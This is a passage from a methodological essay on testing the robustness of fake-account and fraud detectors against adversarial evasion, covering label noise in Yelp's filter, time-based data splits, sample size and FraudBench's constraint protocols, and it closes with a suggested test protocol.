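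The experiments showed the same problem, since the effect on revenue fell only slightly for four of the five detectors as recall rose from 0 to 0.8. Dou and colleagues had no data on which accounts were elite, so they treated every account with more than ten reviews as elite, and their attackers controlled a fixed set of these accounts. The size of the effect depends on these choices, but the general point that high recall can leave much of the effect in place is sounder, because an operator gets more from some accounts than from others.

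For a social network, the equivalent measure might be how many people received a scam link before the ban. A tester should report it alongside the cost of the attack, using the prices and limits in the threat model.

### Checking who made the labels

The labels for Yelp reviewers come from Yelp's own filter, which keeps changing its mind. Amos, Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Reviews in Motion*, revisited 201 businesses eight years after an earlier study and compared the filter's decisions on the same reviews:

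| | Recommended in 2020 | Not recommended in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in 2012 | 56,048 | 2,249 |
| Not recommended in 2012 | 3,566 | 5,059 |

Of the reviews that Yelp did not recommend in 2012, 41.3% were recommended in 2020, while only 3.9% moved the other way. In a separate set of crawls, some reviews changed class up to five times in eleven months. Amos and colleagues warn against treating these classes as ground truth.

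If the labels of the 3,940 reviewers changed at the same rates, about 795 malicious labels and 78 genuine ones would be different eight years later. A detector that predicted every later label correctly would then have an F1 of only 0.72 on the original labels, hardly better than ROBAD's 0.708. This estimate is rough because the rates come from individual reviews rather than reviewers, and the later labels could be wrong too. Still, ROBAD's lead of 0.02 over the next-best model on Yelp is small compared with the likely errors in the labels.

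Yelp's filter also screens out reviews for reasons other than fraud, such as too little detail about the customer's experience. Yelp reported that the software did not recommend 17% of the roughly 22 million reviews posted in 2025. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) found that the filter disproportionately rejects reviews by less-established users. A detector trained on the filter's decisions might learn that a short history is suspicious. Any extra review would then make an account look more genuine, which might help to explain why copied posts worked so well in 2021, although nobody has tested this explanation.

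The Wikipedia labels are better because administrators had removed the vandals. A team without reliable labels can have people review a random sample of the test accounts and report the results for that sample separately. The team should keep the accounts that reviewers find hard to classify. Arp and colleagues point out that removing uncertain cases makes the test data unrealistic, and attacks often work best on these cases.

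### Checking the split, the sample and the runs

The PETGEN and ROBAD papers both use five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the accounts serves once as the test set. Neither paper describes a split by date, so the models may have been trained on accounts from the same period as the test accounts, or a later one.

The effect of splitting data randomly rather than by time varies a lot. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random splits with tests on later data, adjusting for the amount of training data. Across 14 datasets, random splits raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.023 on average. For credit-card fraud, the increase was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 on the full 284,000. The smaller sample contains few frauds, so part of the 0.12 may be due to chance.

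In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a fraud detector's average precision (roughly the area under the precision-recall curve) fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 on data from a later period. Its area under the ROC curve fell less, from 0.977 to 0.853. Fraud was rarer in the later period, which lowers average precision even if the detector is just as good. A team should therefore report the share of fakes in each period beside the scores.

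Choosing settings on the test data causes a similar problem. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) advises against using the test period to select models or set thresholds. *ROBAD* tried six weights for its contrastive loss and up to three layers in each transformer. The best scores in those trials, 0.701 and 0.708, are the paper's main results, and it mentions no separate data for choosing the settings. Some of ROBAD's lead may therefore come from picking the best of several noisy results.

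Sample size limits how reliably detectors can be ranked. If two detectors classify 30% of accounts differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.9 percentage points on Wikipedia and 0.9 on Yelp. The 2.4-point gap in favour of TIES on Wikipedia could easily be chance. ROBAD's lead on Yelp is of similar size but harder to attribute to chance, because Yelp has five times as many accounts.

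This calculation covers only the choice of accounts. Retraining the same model with different random starting values can also change its score, and neither paper reports how much scores varied between folds or runs. Without that information, readers can't tell whether PETGEN's true effect on ROBAD is the reported drop from 0.701 to 0.695, no drop, or a drop several times larger.

### How the evaluation protocol changes the answer

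*FraudBench*, from August 2026, measures how much a robustness result depends on the rules of the test. It uses four public datasets on card fraud, online payment fraud, loan default and simulated card fraud. All are tabular, so each case is one row of features rather than a sequence of events. The models are a small neural network, boosted trees and an ensemble that also includes logistic regression.

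The benchmark applies the same attack under different restrictions. The first version is unrestricted and can change any feature, so it may produce an impossible record, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. A second version runs that attack and then discards the impossible records. A third repairs the record after every step. On the loan data, for example, it recalculates the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term. The most realistic version also freezes the features that an applicant can't change, such as credit-bureau records.

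The table gives the number of valid records whose predicted label changed, averaged over three runs on the undefended neural network.

| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, with some features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payment fraud | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card fraud | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

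When the attack kept its records valid, the loan model's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.308 to 0.105, well below the 0.20 that random ranking would give. When invalid records were instead discarded after the attack, the area was 0.306, and a team relying on that test would conclude that the model was almost immune. The attack failed in that test because it produced invalid records, so the result isn't evidence that the model is robust.

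Freezing features helped the attacker on the loan data because it stopped altered records from breaking other rules. The published success rates imply that the repairing versions with and without freezing each changed about 2,830 labels, but without the freeze, about a quarter of those records still broke some other rule. On the online payment data, freezing protected the model, which relied heavily on features the attacker couldn't control. This supports using signals that are hard to fake, although a row of payment features is very different from a social graph.

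The protocol also changed which model looked best. Under an unrestricted black-box attack on the online payment data, the neural network scored highest, at 0.109, and the boosted trees lowest, at 0.037. With invalid records discarded, the order reversed, with the trees at 0.548 and the neural network at 0.432. But the neural network scored 0.433 with no attack, so the second ranking mostly reflects how the models perform when they aren't attacked. *FraudBench* does not rank the three models under a black-box attack that keeps its records valid.

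*FraudBench* also has weaknesses. It tested its defended networks against the same attack, at the same strength, that it used to train them. It split the data at random and limited the attacker by distance in standardised units rather than by cost. On the card-fraud data, each test set contains only about ten frauds, and the neural network scored 0.683 without an attack, with a standard deviation of 0.189. *FraudBench*'s ranking of defences is therefore less convincing than its comparison of protocols, where the loan result differs by a factor of several hundred.

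A tester could make the same mistake with activity sequences by letting an attack insert any events, then discarding sequences that exceed the platform's rate limits or include friend acceptances the operator couldn't arrange. The few that remain would be weak evidence of how well an attack would work if the operator respected those limits from the start.

### A short test protocol

1. Before training, write down the threat model, the platform's real share of fakes and the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
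2. Train the detector and set its threshold on older accounts. Keep a later period for the final test, and have people check the labels of a random sample.
3. Score a rule that flags everyone, a shallow decision tree and the platform's current detector on the same accounts.
4. Add each account's real next event, then a random permitted event, to see how often labels change without a deliberate attack.
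5. Run known attacks, then design at least one against the finished detector, with full access to its parameters. Every attack should add only permitted events.
6. Count a success only when the detector flagged a fake account before the attack and misses it afterwards. Record separately whether the account can still carry out its abuse, and at what cost.
7. Retrain at least five times with different random starting values, and compare detectors at the same false-positive rate.
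8. If anyone changes the defence in response to the results, design a new attack against the new version.

The table below is for recording the results. The published figures for ROBAD on Wikipedia would fill only part of the "no attack" row: 82% of fake accounts flagged, 51% of genuine accounts flagged, and a precision of 8% if 5% of accounts are fake. For performance under attack, the paper gives only F1, which doesn't show how many vandals escaped detection.

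| Test | Fakes flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision at the real share of fakes | Fakes newly missed | Cost per hidden account | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 100% | 100% | The share of fakes | – | – | – |
| Shallow decision tree | | | | – | – | |
| Current detector | | | | – | – | |
| New detector, no attack | | | | – | – | |
| Real next event added | | | | | – | |
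| Random permitted event added | | | | | | |
| Strongest known attack | | | | | | |
| Adaptive attack, all evasions | | | | | | |
| Adaptive attack, abuse continues | | | | | | |
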